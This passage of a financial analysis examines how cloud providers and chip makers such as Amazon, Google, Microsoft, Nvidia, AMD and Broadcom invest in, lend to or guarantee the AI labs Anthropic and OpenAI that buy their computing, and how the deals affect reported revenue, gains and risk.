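If Anthropic's shares end the year at $119.68, the first profits Amazon reports under this treatment would include a gain of about $138 billion before tax, almost five times its operating income for the third quarter. About $104 billion of that would come from Amazon's 1.64 billion shares of preferred stock, which it last valued at about $56.40 each. The other $34 billion would come from notes with about $1.0 billion of principal, which converted into shares now worth $35 billion.

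At the IPO price, the gain would be about $67 billion. Even at November's low, it would be $49 billion, nearly as much as in the record second quarter.

After that, each $10 change in Anthropic's share price would move Amazon's pre-tax income by about $19 billion. A fall from $119.68 to the IPO price within one quarter would cost Amazon $71 billion on paper, enough to offset its operating income for that quarter and probably the next. Baker's objection would then apply in reverse, because Amazon's earnings would make its business look much worse than it is.

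Changes in the value of the notes that didn't convert should stay in other comprehensive income until those notes convert. They can convert into about 1.55 billion shares, so a $10 rise in Anthropic's share price adds about $15.5 billion to Amazon's net worth but nothing to its profit.

Anthropic will probably report more losses on the notes. Amazon's ownership cap kept most of them from converting into shares, though Mowshowitz dismissed the $80 billion loss partly because he considered them "already de facto converted". His description fits what Amazon wants, since the shares are worth far more than repayment. If Anthropic still records the notes at fair value and its shares end the year at $119.68, it will have to report a further charge of about $76 billion for the fourth quarter.

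### Who set the prices

In theory, an investor that is also a supplier could create gains like these for itself. Amazon revalues all its Anthropic preferred stock when a new round sets a new price, so it could overpay for a few new shares and write up all its old ones. In the second quarter, it bought $5 billion of stock in the May round and recorded a $50.5 billion gain. If Amazon had set the May price, there would be very little reason to trust that gain.

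Amazon put no cash into the February round, so its $12.3 billion gain did not depend on a price Amazon had offered, though other suppliers may have taken part in the round.

In May the large cloud companies supplied $15 billion (23%) of the $65 billion that Anthropic raised. Amazon alone supplied less than 8% of the total. Your AI Reference (2026) names seven investment firms that led the round, including Sequoia and Capital Group. None of them sells computing, and lead investors usually negotiate the price.

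Suppliers other than Amazon had a similar share of the IPO, committing $26.0 billion in a separate sale, compared with $93.5 billion in the main offering. Investors in the main offering therefore took about 78% of the combined total. Anthropic set aside up to a fifth of the IPO shares for individual investors, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026).

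A subtler argument is that Amazon's promise to supply computing helped justify a valuation that then produced a gain for Amazon, even if Amazon set no price. The April promise of more capacity gave investors reason to expect faster growth from Anthropic. Five weeks later they valued Anthropic at $965 billion, and Amazon reported a record profit.

This is probably true, since Anthropic was short of capacity and investors knew it. But the deal also obliged Anthropic to pay at least $110 billion. An obligation that large makes a company less valuable unless its customers pay more than the computing costs, and investors had to believe that Anthropic's customers would.

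Anthropic's revenue growth gave investors grounds to value it more highly, and between May and the IPO its valuation grew only slightly faster than its sales. AllMind calculated that the $965 billion valuation was 20.5 times the $47 billion annualized revenue Anthropic reported in May. The IPO price valued the company at about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. At $119.68 a share, the multiple is about 32, so much of the increase since the IPO probably comes from investors paying more for each dollar of revenue.

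Public buyers also had far more information than investors in the private rounds, because they could read Anthropic's S-1, including the AWS minimum and the losses on the notes, before deciding what to pay. They had no cloud contracts to win by overpaying. They still paid $83, and later more, which is good evidence that Amazon's gains through September did not depend on inflated private valuations. Amazon had valued its preferred stock at $56.40 a share, below the lowest price Anthropic's shares have traded at since the IPO.

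But a market price is weaker evidence of what Amazon's whole stake is worth. The IPO sold less than a tenth of Anthropic's outstanding shares, and the price rose by 62% between its late November low and the close reported on 3 December, adding about $89 billion on paper to the value of Amazon's 1.94 billion shares. To sell its whole stake, Amazon would have to find buyers for 1.7 times as many shares as the biggest IPO in history sold, and it probably couldn't do that quickly without pushing the price down.

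## Other cloud companies that fund the AI labs they supply

AI labs have signed some of their largest computing contracts with suppliers that invested nothing in them. OpenAI's contract with Oracle, for example, is nearly three times the size of Anthropic's minimum commitment to Amazon. A lab doesn't need a supplier's investment to sign a contract this large, but the investment can affect which supplier gets the work, how soon the lab can afford it, and how much the supplier loses if the lab fails.

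Amazon's deal with Anthropic isn't unusual among those that include an investment. Google's is similar and somewhat larger. Of these deals, Amazon's with OpenAI best fits the charge of circular financing.

### Google and Anthropic

Google competes with Anthropic through its Gemini models, but it also rents its AI chips, called TPUs, to Anthropic and sells Claude to its cloud customers. Zinner found in the S-1 that Google bought about $10.0 billion of the same nonvoting preferred stock that Amazon bought in April, under an agreement Google signed in March 2026.

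Google may have invested more in Anthropic in May. Large cloud companies supplied $15 billion of that month's funding round, including $5 billion from Amazon. The other $10 billion could include a second investment by Google, or Anthropic could have counted Google's first $10 billion toward the round.

Google also agreed to provide up to $20 billion more if Anthropic asks for it by December 2030. The money depends on conditions in certain computing agreements with third parties, and on Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months reaching set targets. Anthropic says it has exceeded those targets in the past, but Rijo found that Anthropic redacted the targets from the published agreement. Google also had an option to buy shares alongside the IPO, and buying them would reduce the $20 billion by up to $10 billion.

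The revenue targets make Google's money less useful to Anthropic in a crisis than Amazon's. If Claude's sales fell sharply, Google could defer its funding just when Anthropic needed cash, while Amazon would still have to pay once it had delivered enough capacity. But the targets also make it harder to accuse Google of buying its own revenue, because Google can withhold money if Anthropic doesn't sell enough to its own customers.

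Anthropic's minimum commitment to Google rose during the autumn. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives about $111 billion from the draft prospectus. The S-1 of 26 October gave $114.5 billion, and the amendment a week later gave $121.3 billion. Cape Fear Advisors found the same figure in the next amendment, on 10 November. The companies amended the contract through October, according to Sean, so the increase probably reflects new orders rather than a correction.

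Anthropic's contract with Google runs from April 2026 to July 2033 and averages $16.5 billion a year, 50% more than the AWS minimum. It also includes a true-up. Anthropic can leave only if Google seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix the breach.

Anthropic expects to spend much more than this on Google's chips. It has committed to buy more TPU capacity from Google and other providers, for delivery between 2028 and 2031, at an estimated cost of $125 billion to $150 billion. Anthropic omits that estimate from its table of contractual commitments because the final cost depends on how much capacity the providers deliver and on what terms.

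An earlier press report put Anthropic's Google Cloud commitment at $200 billion over five years. Zinner declines to say that the S-1 corrects that report, since its figure and the report's may cover different agreements. The right figure to compare with Amazon's $110.0 billion is $121.3 billion, because Anthropic owes that amount whether or not it uses the capacity.

### Microsoft and Anthropic

In November 2025 Microsoft promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic promised to spend $30 billion on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Parekh's figure for the Azure commitment, from the draft prospectus, was about $31 billion. The S-1 then gave a minimum of $44.9 billion, about 50% more than the companies had announced. Microsoft's promised investment doesn't appear to have increased.

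Payments were due to begin in November 2026, a year after the companies signed the contract, and average $6.7 billion a year until mid-2033. Anthropic can cancel capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver, and this right could matter. Sean notes that Microsoft told investors in October that some of the processors it rents from other companies were arriving late. Those processors may not have been meant for Anthropic, but Microsoft's $44.9 billion is a little less certain than Amazon's $110.0 billion.

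Neither company has said how much of the $5 billion Microsoft has paid. AllMind quotes Anthropic's statement that its February 2026 funding round included "a portion" of the money, and the S-1 gives no amount.

*OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温* (陆, 2026) reports that Microsoft gained $3.2 billion on its Anthropic investment between April and June 2026. Anthropic's share price rose by about 137% between the February and May rounds. If the whole gain came from shares that Microsoft bought in February, it paid about $2.3 billion for them. It could have bought more in May without recording a gain on the new shares, so its total investment may be higher.

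### Amazon and OpenAI

In February 2026, Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, twice as much as it offered Anthropic. The first installment was $15 billion. At the same time, OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to its $38 billion AWS contract from November 2025.

Amazon's offered investment in OpenAI equals about 36% of what OpenAI has committed to spend on AWS, compared with 23% for Anthropic. OpenAI's purchases will also start slowly, so Amazon's money could cover most of OpenAI's early AWS bills, as it could have covered Anthropic's in 2024.

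The conditions on the remaining $35 billion are quite different from those in the Anthropic deal. If OpenAI lists on the stock market, which it hasn't done yet, Amazon must invest whatever remains of that commitment, subject to some conditions. A listing would probably also raise a lot of money from the public, so Amazon's payment would arrive when OpenAI needed it less.

OpenAI hasn't published a prospectus, so outsiders can't check whether its customers pay it more than it spends on computing, as Anthropic's customers do. The public terms also don't show how much of the $138 billion OpenAI would owe if it used less computing than planned.

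### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft started funding OpenAI, which buys its computing, before Amazon started funding Anthropic. It first invested in 2019 and has promised $13 billion in total, of which it had paid $11.9 billion by the end of June 2026, according to 陆. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI at the time.

Microsoft's investment in OpenAI can now account for only a small part of the revenue it receives from the company. That revenue was $24.1 billion in the year to June 2026, about twice what Microsoft had invested over seven years. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, found that Microsoft earned another $10 billion from OpenAI in the July to September quarter. That was 11% of Microsoft's total revenue and more than it made from Xbox. Amazon depends much less on Anthropic, whose AWS bill that quarter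 was at most 2.4% of Amazon's total sales.

Some of Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI is a share of OpenAI's sales, not payment for computing. Jackson Ader, an analyst at the bank KeyBanc, wanted to know how much, because he would think more highly of Microsoft's AI business if most of the money came from services.

OpenAI also owed Microsoft $6.0 billion at the end of June, equal to about three months of that year's average revenue. This was a mild form of vendor financing, since Microsoft had supplied the service but had not yet been paid. Business customers often pay a month or more after receiving a bill, so the debt doesn't by itself suggest that OpenAI was struggling to pay.

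Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, and 陆 both report an estimate of how much of Microsoft's AI revenue comes from OpenAI. 陆 explains that the calculation divides the $24.1 billion by about $34 billion of AI revenue for the year. But the $34 billion is also an estimate, based on an annual rate of more than $37 billion that Microsoft gave in the spring, and the two figures may not cover the same products. The 70% is therefore approximate, though the dependence is clearly large.

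### Large contracts without a supplier's investment

The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that OpenAI had agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing from Oracle over roughly five years, starting in 2027. Oracle is a partner in Stargate, OpenAI's data center project, but it didn't give OpenAI cash in return for the contract. Oracle has much less spare cash than Amazon or Google and has to borrow heavily to build the capacity. It would still owe its lenders if OpenAI couldn't pay.

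Anthropic's largest contract of this kind is with SpaceXAI, the SpaceX subsidiary that develops the Grok models. According to SpaceX's S-1, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic agreed in May to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 to use SpaceX's Colossus data centers. The payments total nearly $45 billion (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, 2026).

By October the amount had grown to as much as $120.5 billion. Anthropic expected SpaceXAI to finish delivering the capacity in December 2026, after which Anthropic would pay about $3.1 billion a month.

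Anthropic would probably owe far less than $120.5 billion if it left early. Either company can cancel on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027, so Anthropic could be out of both agreements by the end of June. Seven months at $3.1 billion a month comes to about $22 billion, less than a fifth of the maximum. The amount Anthropic can't avoid paying Amazon is about five times as large, even though SpaceXAI's announced total is higher than Amazon's.

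Anthropic probably pays extra for this flexibility. SpaceXAI's bills may well make up much of the $5.0 billion of expensive short-term compute that Rijo reports for the third quarter, because the May agreements alone came to $3.75 billion a quarter. Anthropic's supply of compute is also less certain, because SpaceX can cancel too and use the chips for Grok.

SpaceX has not invested in Anthropic but depends on it far more than Amazon does. Cape Fear Advisors found that the yearly value of Anthropic's contract with SpaceX was equal to 63% of SpaceX's revenue, compared with 4.1% for Google's parent Alphabet, 2.1% for Microsoft and 1.5% for Amazon. SpaceX told investors about the contract shortly before its June IPO, which raised $75 billion according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

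### What the supplier's investment changes

Oracle invested nothing in OpenAI to win the largest of these commitments. Microsoft's $13 billion investment is only about 5% of the second largest, OpenAI's $250 billion commitment, and most of that money came before OpenAI made it. If suppliers were mainly buying these contracts with their investments, the largest commitments should come with the most money. The seven deals don't show that suppliers have to pay labs to place large orders, though seven is too few to prove much, especially when several of their terms are secret.

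Anthropic's minimum commitments to Google and Microsoft grew by billions of dollars in the autumn of 2026, though neither company announced a larger investment. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* attributes the contracts to unexpectedly high demand for Anthropic's products Claude Code and Cowork. Anthropic's total commitments have since reached $895.4 billion, almost all for compute and infrastructure.

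The investments also don't explain why Anthropic can end its deal with SpaceXAI early but not its deal with Amazon. Amazon is building new data centers for Anthropic and needs a long commitment to recover the cost. SpaceX trains its own models at the sites it rents to Anthropic, so it can use the chips itself if Anthropic leaves. Oracle's position is closer to Amazon's, so it would have good reason to demand a firm commitment from OpenAI even though it hasn't invested in the company.

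A supplier's investment matters most when a lab can't yet pay for the computing it wants. Anthropic was in that position in 2024, and OpenAI may be in it now. Anthropic can now pay for its computing, so its suppliers are mostly competing with one another for its business.

Another reason Amazon and Google compete for that business is that both want customers for their own chips. A lab has to adapt some of its software to each type of chip, and after doing so it is more likely to order the next generation. A cloud company that has invested in a lab might also charge it less or give it scarce capacity first, since the company's stake gains value if the lab grows. Nobody can test this without knowing what each lab pays for computing.

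The investment also increases what the supplier can lose. Suppose a cloud company spends $30 billion on data centers for a lab, the lab fails, and the company recovers half of that money from other customers. It loses $15 billion. If it had also invested $10 billion in the lab, it could lose $25 billion. Shares in a customer are a poor hedge against losing that customer, because they become worthless at about the same time the orders stop.

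### Why several suppliers make a lab less captive

Anthropic's $110.0 billion commitment to Amazon is now only about 12% of its total commitments, less than its minimum commitment to Google. Critics who accept that Anthropic's demand is real could still argue that Amazon's investment has made it a captive customer, but that argument was more plausible when AWS was Anthropic's main cloud provider.

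Anthropic also says it can move work between suppliers. *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company as saying it manages its computing "as a single, fungible pool from multiple strategic partners". The pool includes Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and Nvidia and AMD processors. If Anthropic were dissatisfied with Amazon's chips, it could place its next order with Google.

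However, Anthropic would save very little by moving work it has already committed to Amazon. If it owes Amazon $11 billion for a year of computing and moves $3 billion of the work to Google, it has to pay Google for the extra capacity. It will also owe Amazon the $3 billion as a true-up, unless it makes up the difference at Amazon later.

These commitments already cover much of what Anthropic spends on computing. Its minimums with Amazon, Google and Microsoft average about $34 billion a year in total, and at its third-quarter rate it spends about $39 billion a year across all suppliers. Its computing needs are growing quickly, so it will have plenty of new orders to place. But if that growth stopped, it would have very little freedom to move spending between suppliers.

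The investors' shares don't give them much control either. Amazon and Google hold nonvoting stock under ownership caps, and each knows that Anthropic can take new business to the other. They also compete with each other in cloud computing and AI models, so they have little reason to act together as shareholders.

OpenAI was much closer to being a captive customer. Microsoft was once its exclusive cloud provider, and until October 2025 had the right to match other suppliers' offers for new computing. Microsoft gave up that right in the same agreement that included OpenAI's $250 billion Azure commitment, in effect exchanging some of its control over OpenAI for a large order. In April 2026 the companies also changed their remaining exclusivity terms to let OpenAI offer its models and products through other clouds.

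### How overlapping stakes concentrate risk

When a lab uses several suppliers, an investor's money is less likely to return directly to that investor, but it can still circulate among the cloud companies and labs. Suppose Google buys $1 billion of Anthropic shares and Anthropic spends the money at AWS. Amazon then uses that money to buy $1 billion of OpenAI shares, and OpenAI spends it at Microsoft. Amazon and Microsoft each report $1 billion of revenue from a lab, but Google's original $1 billion funded both sales. Because no supplier funded its own sale, checking each pair of supplier and lab separately would not reveal the circulation.

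Investors need to add the suppliers' payments together to catch this. Amazon, Google and Microsoft gave Anthropic at most $35 billion in 2026, assuming Google made a second purchase in May and Microsoft paid its full $5 billion. That is less than 13% of the $276.2 billion minimum that Anthropic owes the three companies. If Anthropic also received the $35 billion that Amazon and Google have conditionally promised, the total would be about a quarter of that minimum.

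That $35 billion is still slightly more than Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026, although that revenue was already enough to pay for Anthropic's computing. OpenAI may have relied more than Anthropic on its suppliers' money. Amazon's first $15 billion may have helped OpenAI pay Microsoft, which would make Microsoft's revenue look more independent of supplier funding than it was.

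Owning shares in both labs protects Amazon and Microsoft against some losses. If customers moved from Claude to ChatGPT, Amazon would lose business from Anthropic but might gain some from OpenAI. It would have no such protection if businesses decided they needed less AI, or if cheaper models forced both labs to cut prices. Both labs would then struggle at once, and Amazon would have to find other uses for the computing capacity while its shares in them lost value.

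Microsoft's exposure is as concentrated as Amazon's. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised Microsoft a combined $295 billion, compared with $248 billion for Amazon. The suppliers also depend on one another's decisions. If Google deferred its funding because Anthropic had missed a revenue target, Anthropic would have less cash to pay Amazon and Microsoft. Anthropic's large reserves make this a small risk for now.

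Shareholders can't always see these connections in company accounts. Cape Fear Advisors found that Alphabet's filings in 2026 called Anthropic "a private company", while SpaceX's quarterly report called it "Customer B". The related-party section of Anthropic's prospectus leaves out the investor-suppliers because it covers holders of voting shares. Someone who owns shares in both Alphabet and Amazon might think they had spread their risk, without noticing how much both companies rely on Anthropic.

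### The deals compared

The table is current as of early December 2026. The figures for Anthropic's commitments come from its filings. Those for OpenAI come from announcements and press reports, and may include amounts that OpenAI isn't obligated to spend.

| Supplier and lab | Money paid | Money conditionally promised | Lab's commitment | Release conditions | Cancellation rights | Ownership limit |
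| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8.0 billion by the end of 2025 and $10.0 billion in 2026 | Up to $15.0 billion | At least $110.0 billion, to April 2036 | Amazon delivers capacity and Anthropic asks for the money | Only for Amazon's uncured material breach | 12%, unless Amazon waives it |
| Google and Anthropic | About $10.0 billion in 2026, possibly $20 billion, plus earlier investments | Up to $20 billion, less up to $10 billion if Google used its IPO option | At least $121.3 billion, to July 2033 | Revenue targets and conditions in other computing agreements | Only for Google's uncured serious breach | 14.99%, unless Google waives it |
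| Microsoft and Anthropic | Undisclosed, perhaps $2.3 billion or more | The rest of up to $5 billion | At least $44.9 billion, to mid-2033 | Not disclosed | For Microsoft's uncured serious breach, or for capacity it hasn't delivered | None disclosed |
| Amazon and OpenAI | $15 billion initially | Up to $35 billion | About $138 billion | An OpenAI listing would trigger the remainder, subject to conditions | Not disclosed | None disclosed |
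| Microsoft and OpenAI | $11.9 billion by June 2026 | $1.1 billion | $250 billion | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | None disclosed |
| Oracle and OpenAI | None | None | About $300 billion over roughly five years from 2027 | Not applicable | Not disclosed | Not applicable |
| SpaceXAI and Anthropic | None announced | None announced | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | Not applicable | Either company, on 90 days' notice after January and March 2027 | Not applicable |

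## Chip makers that finance their customers

Some chip makers tie their support to purchases more tightly than Amazon does. Broadcom has agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion, which Anthropic can use only to rent Broadcom's chips, and AMD gives its own shares to OpenAI as OpenAI buys AMD chips. Amazon's cash comes with no known restriction on how Anthropic spends it.

A chip maker wants to be paid on delivery, but the buyer may need several years to earn back the price. Many AI companies can't borrow enough on their own to pay that soon. OpenAI has no investment-grade credit rating, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia may guarantee $250bn so OpenAI can afford the data centre*, so many lenders would consider it too risky. A chip maker with plenty of cash and good credit can help such a customer by buying its shares, giving it shares in the chip maker, guaranteeing its payments or accepting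 a promissory note instead of cash.

### Shares bought in stages: Nvidia and OpenAI

In September 2025, Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI planned to install at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, and Nvidia would invest part of the money as each gigawatt went into service. A letter of intent usually doesn't oblige either company to complete the plan.

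If Nvidia had invested in equal stages, OpenAI would have received $10 billion per gigawatt. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had estimated a few weeks earlier that a one-gigawatt data center contains about $35 billion of Nvidia's products. Nvidia's investment would therefore have covered about 29% of the price of its own equipment. OpenAI or its partners would have had to find the other $25 billion, plus the cost of the building and power supply.

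Paying in stages limits the investor's loss. If OpenAI had failed after two gigawatts, Nvidia could have lost the $20 billion it had paid for shares, but it would not have had to invest the other $80 billion. By then it would also have sold about $70 billion of equipment, all of which it could have reported as revenue if the shares were worth what it paid for them.

The companies never completed the investment in that form. BingX's *Nvidia Nears $30 Billion OpenAI Funding Agreement After Earlier $100 Billion Pledge* (2026) reported on 20 February that Nvidia was close to investing $30 billion instead. OpenAI announced that amount a week later as part of a larger funding round. The new investment reportedly didn't depend on how many gigawatts OpenAI installed. Nvidia had taken a stake in OpenAI by October, according to APA's *Broadcom leiht Anthropic Milliarden für Chips* (2026), so Nvidia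 has paid at least part of the money.

BingX wrote that the smaller investment unsettled markets, partly because investors expected OpenAI to spend much of the money on Nvidia hardware. A large investment looks like Nvidia paying for its own sales, but a small one raises doubts about whether OpenAI can afford to buy.

OpenAI could also buy from Nvidia's competitors. Two weeks after signing the letter of intent, it agreed to buy 6 gigawatts of chips from AMD, Nvidia's main rival.

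### Warrants: AMD and OpenAI

A warrant is a right to buy a company's shares at a fixed price. In October 2025 AMD granted OpenAI warrants for up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, at one cent each, or $1.6 million for all of them.

AMD releases the shares in batches. OpenAI earns the first batch when it deploys one gigawatt of AMD chips, and the rest as its purchases rise to 6 gigawatts. AMD's share price must also reach a series of targets, up to $600, and OpenAI must meet technical and commercial milestones. At $600 a share, 160 million shares would be worth $96 billion.

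AMD pays no cash. OpenAI could sell the shares on the stock market and use the proceeds to buy more chips. The cash would then come from the investors who bought the shares, and AMD's other shareholders would bear the cost, because each would own a smaller part of the company.

If OpenAI failed halfway through the order, it would not earn the warrants tied to later purchases. AMD would lose those sales, any unpaid bills, and whatever it had spent preparing for the orders. But the warrants don't give AMD a stake in OpenAI that it would have to write off. They cost AMD's shareholders the most if everything goes well, since OpenAI receives every share only if it buys all 6 gigawatts and AMD's stock reaches $600.

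#### Why warrants reduce revenue

Like Amazon, a chip maker that buys a customer's shares at fair value still reports as revenue the full price of what it sells to that customer, but the accounting for warrants is different.

A chip maker might sell a customer $10 billion of chips and give the customer $1 billion worth of warrants on its own stock. If the chip maker receives nothing for the warrants except the order, the customer has effectively paid $9 billion for the chips, and the chip maker reports $9 billion of revenue. The rule on payments to customers, which also applies to Amazon, treats a gift of shares as a discount, like a cash rebate.

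The important difference between Nvidia's and AMD's deals with OpenAI is whether the supplier gets something of equal value in return. Nvidia would get OpenAI shares for its money, while AMD gets only OpenAI's business for its warrants.

AMD's revenue may nevertheless reflect only a small part of what the warrants cost its shareholders. Under accounting rules, AMD values the warrants on the date it grants them, allowing for the chance that the stock will miss its targets. It deducts that value from revenue as it sells the chips, and the deduction doesn't grow if its share price later rises. If the warrants were worth an average of $100 each on the grant date, AMD would deduct $16 billion over the whole order. If the share price reached $600, its shareholders would have given up $96 billion of stock.

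### Guarantees: Nvidia, CoreWeave and OpenAI

CoreWeave is a neocloud, a smaller cloud company that specializes in AI computing. It buys Nvidia's chips, largely with borrowed money, and rents them out. In September 2025 it disclosed that, until April 2032, Nvidia must buy computing capacity that CoreWeave can't sell to other customers. Nvidia's order had an initial value of $6.3 billion.

Nvidia's promise to be a customer of last resort helps CoreWeave borrow, because banks that lend it money to buy chips worry that nobody will rent them. Nvidia is paid for the chips when it sells them and pays CoreWeave only if demand falls short.

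Suppose CoreWeave builds capacity that it could rent out for $1 billion a year, but customers rent only $700 million worth. Nvidia pays the remaining $300 million and can use that capacity. Nvidia loses very little if its engineers need the computing, but otherwise it has paid for idle chips that it made and sold.

Nvidia's promise doesn't protect CoreWeave's lenders from every loss. They and CoreWeave's shareholders would bear the losses if CoreWeave owed more than Nvidia has agreed to pay, or if it ran its data centers so badly that it had no working capacity to sell.

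Nvidia would normally report the full price of the chips as revenue when it sells them. If it later pays CoreWeave for computing, it records the payment as an expense up to the value of the computing and subtracts any excess from revenue. A promise that supports sales today could therefore reduce reported revenue several years later.

Nvidia has used this approach more widely. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Nvidia offers deals to neoclouds in which it guarantees minimum payments. Nvidia's commitments under multi-year cloud agreements had risen from $12.6 billion to $26.0 billion in one quarter of 2025, according to a copy of its results from Boardroom Alpha. Nvidia said these agreements support its research and its own cloud service, so the total doesn't measure how much it spends on helping customers.

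Arrangements like these make it hard to tell the supplier from the customer. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) maps relationships between AI companies using more than 13,000 public documents. It points out that a closed loop has no clear upstream or downstream end and can be a sign of a healthy industry or of anticompetitive behavior. Nvidia's relationship with CoreWeave could be read either way, depending on whether Nvidia needs the computing it buys.

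#### The $105 billion guarantee for OpenAI

In August 2026 Nvidia made a much larger promise to help OpenAI lease a data center in Ohio. It agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion and to invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy, the SoftBank-owned developer of the site (Rooprai and Bautzer, *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee*, Reuters). OpenAI's lease runs for ten years, and the site will have 8 gigawatts of computing capacity (*OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee*, Axios, 2026).

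Nvidia considered guaranteeing about $250 billion of OpenAI's data-centre financing. During the talks, The Next Web's *Nvidia in talks to backstop $250bn of OpenAI’s data-centre financing* explained that the guarantee would require no cash from Nvidia unless OpenAI or the project fell short. If OpenAI stopped paying, Nvidia would have to cover the guaranteed amount, and the site's owner and lenders would bear any further loss.

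The maximum is slightly less than the $115.8 billion in revenue that Nvidia reported for its latest quarter. Nvidia could probably survive paying it, especially if the payments were spread over several years. But it would be paying just as OpenAI was ordering fewer chips, and it might receive much less in return than from CoreWeave, which at least has to provide computing.

OpenAI's promised rent is not revenue for Nvidia, because Nvidia doesn't own the site. The guarantee supports Nvidia's sales indirectly by making it possible to build the site that will house its chips. Nvidia must record a liability for the guarantee's estimated value, which should be far below the $105 billion maximum. For example, a 10% chance of paying half the maximum would mean an expected cost of about $5.3 billion. Nvidia might have to deduct the guarantee's estimated value from chip revenue if the guarantee was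 effectively part of the price it offered OpenAI.

Nvidia has now offered OpenAI a $30 billion investment and a $105 billion guarantee. The $135 billion total is more than the abandoned $100 billion plan, but Nvidia would pay out the guarantee only if something goes wrong, so OpenAI gets much less cash than it would have under that plan.

### Notes instead of rent: Broadcom and Anthropic

Broadcom turns Google's TPU designs into chips that factories can make. Anthropic has committed to pay $125.2 billion to lease TPU capacity for five years, and Broadcom's $42 billion of financing could cover about a third of that, according to KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*.

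When rent comes due, Anthropic can pay part of it by issuing a note to Broadcom. No cash passes from Broadcom to Anthropic. Rijo found that the notes carry 9% annual interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them while in breach of the agreement. Broadcom adds the interest to the debt each quarter instead of collecting it.

If Anthropic paid the rent in equal quarterly amounts, each bill would be about $6.3 billion. If it paid one bill with $4.2 billion in cash and a $2.1 billion note, after five years it would owe about $3.3 billion on the note at 9% interest, or almost $4.0 billion at 13%.

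This is expensive credit for a company with such large reserves, especially since Amazon's notes carry no interest. Anthropic said it didn't expect to sell any notes to Broadcom before its IPO, and it may never need to. The facility is more useful as a backup for when chips arrive faster than customers' payments.

Broadcom's credit would be an unreliable reserve for Anthropic in a crisis. Certain defaults could make a large part of the lease payable immediately and restrict Anthropic's use of the notes to pay it.

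Broadcom would bear the first loss if Anthropic failed to repay the notes. It would already have paid to have the chips made, and it might recover only part of the cost by leasing them to someone else. As partial protection, Anthropic deposited cash in a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit in April 2026. The notes can also convert into Anthropic shares, and Broadcom can bring in another company to provide the financing, which could transfer some of the risk.

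Broadcom can generally report lease income when Anthropic pays with a note, as long as it expects to collect the debt. In the example, Broadcom would earn $6.3 billion in rent for the quarter but receive only $4.2 billion in cash. If the accounting rules treat the lease as a sale, Broadcom would report more of the revenue when it delivers the chips, which would widen the gap. Interest on the note would add to Broadcom's income over time but wouldn't count as chip revenue.

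#### Bringing in outside lenders

Broadcom has since found a way to get cash sooner. On 26 October 2026, the day Anthropic published its S-1, four financial companies announced a $63 billion transaction to buy Broadcom's chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) says a new company will own the equipment. Lenders with the first claim on that company will provide part of the money, and Blackstone has committed to financing with a second claim.

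Broadcom keeps some of the risk because it promised "residual value support" equal to the full amount of the first-claim loans. Such a promise normally protects lenders if used equipment is worth less than expected. Suppose Anthropic fails when the first-claim lenders are still owed $40 billion, and the chips sell for only $25 billion. Broadcom might have to cover the $15 billion shortfall, while Blackstone could lose its whole loan.

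Broadcom also supported a $35 billion chip order for Anthropic that Apollo and Blackstone helped finance. Campbell and Pau, in *Inside Broadcom's Bold Move to Boost Demand for Its Chips*, called this a risky attempt to increase demand. Outside lenders make the arrangements less circular because their money doesn't come from Broadcom. But if they lend mainly because Broadcom has promised to cover their losses, their loans aren't strong evidence that they trust Anthropic to pay.

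Broadcom's business depends much more on Anthropic than Amazon's does. Broadcom expects about $115 billion of AI chip revenue in its 2027 financial year, and APA reported that Anthropic would supply about a third of its AI revenue that year. Analysts at the bank Mizuho had estimated $42 billion from Anthropic in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware, which would be 37% of the $115 billion. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that Broadcom's position as both supplier and lender creates potential conflicts of interest and could affect Anthropic's access to computing power.

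### How closely each supplier ties its money to purchases

How close the tie is depends on whether the customer has to buy the supplier's products to get the support and whether it can spend the support on anything else. The table ranks the arrangements from closest to loosest. It includes Nvidia's original plan for OpenAI, although the companies replaced it.

| Rank | Arrangement | What releases the support | What the customer can use it for |
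| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Broadcom's notes for Anthropic, up to $42 billion | Anthropic owes rent on Broadcom's chips | Only that rent |
| 2 | AMD's warrants for OpenAI, up to 160 million shares | OpenAI buys and deploys AMD chips, and AMD's stock reaches its targets | Anything, if OpenAI sells the shares |
| 3 | Nvidia's original plan for OpenAI, up to $100 billion | OpenAI installs each gigawatt of Nvidia systems | No restriction announced |
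| 4 | Nvidia's promise to CoreWeave, initially $6.3 billion | CoreWeave has capacity it can't sell | No restriction announced |
| 5 | Amazon's April deal with Anthropic, up to $25 billion | $10 billion already paid; Amazon delivers capacity before Anthropic can draw the rest | No restriction disclosed |

Broadcom comes first because Anthropic can't separate the loan from the purchase, since every dollar from the notes goes to rent. OpenAI's warrants from AMD also depend on purchases, but OpenAI could sell the shares and spend the money on Nvidia chips.

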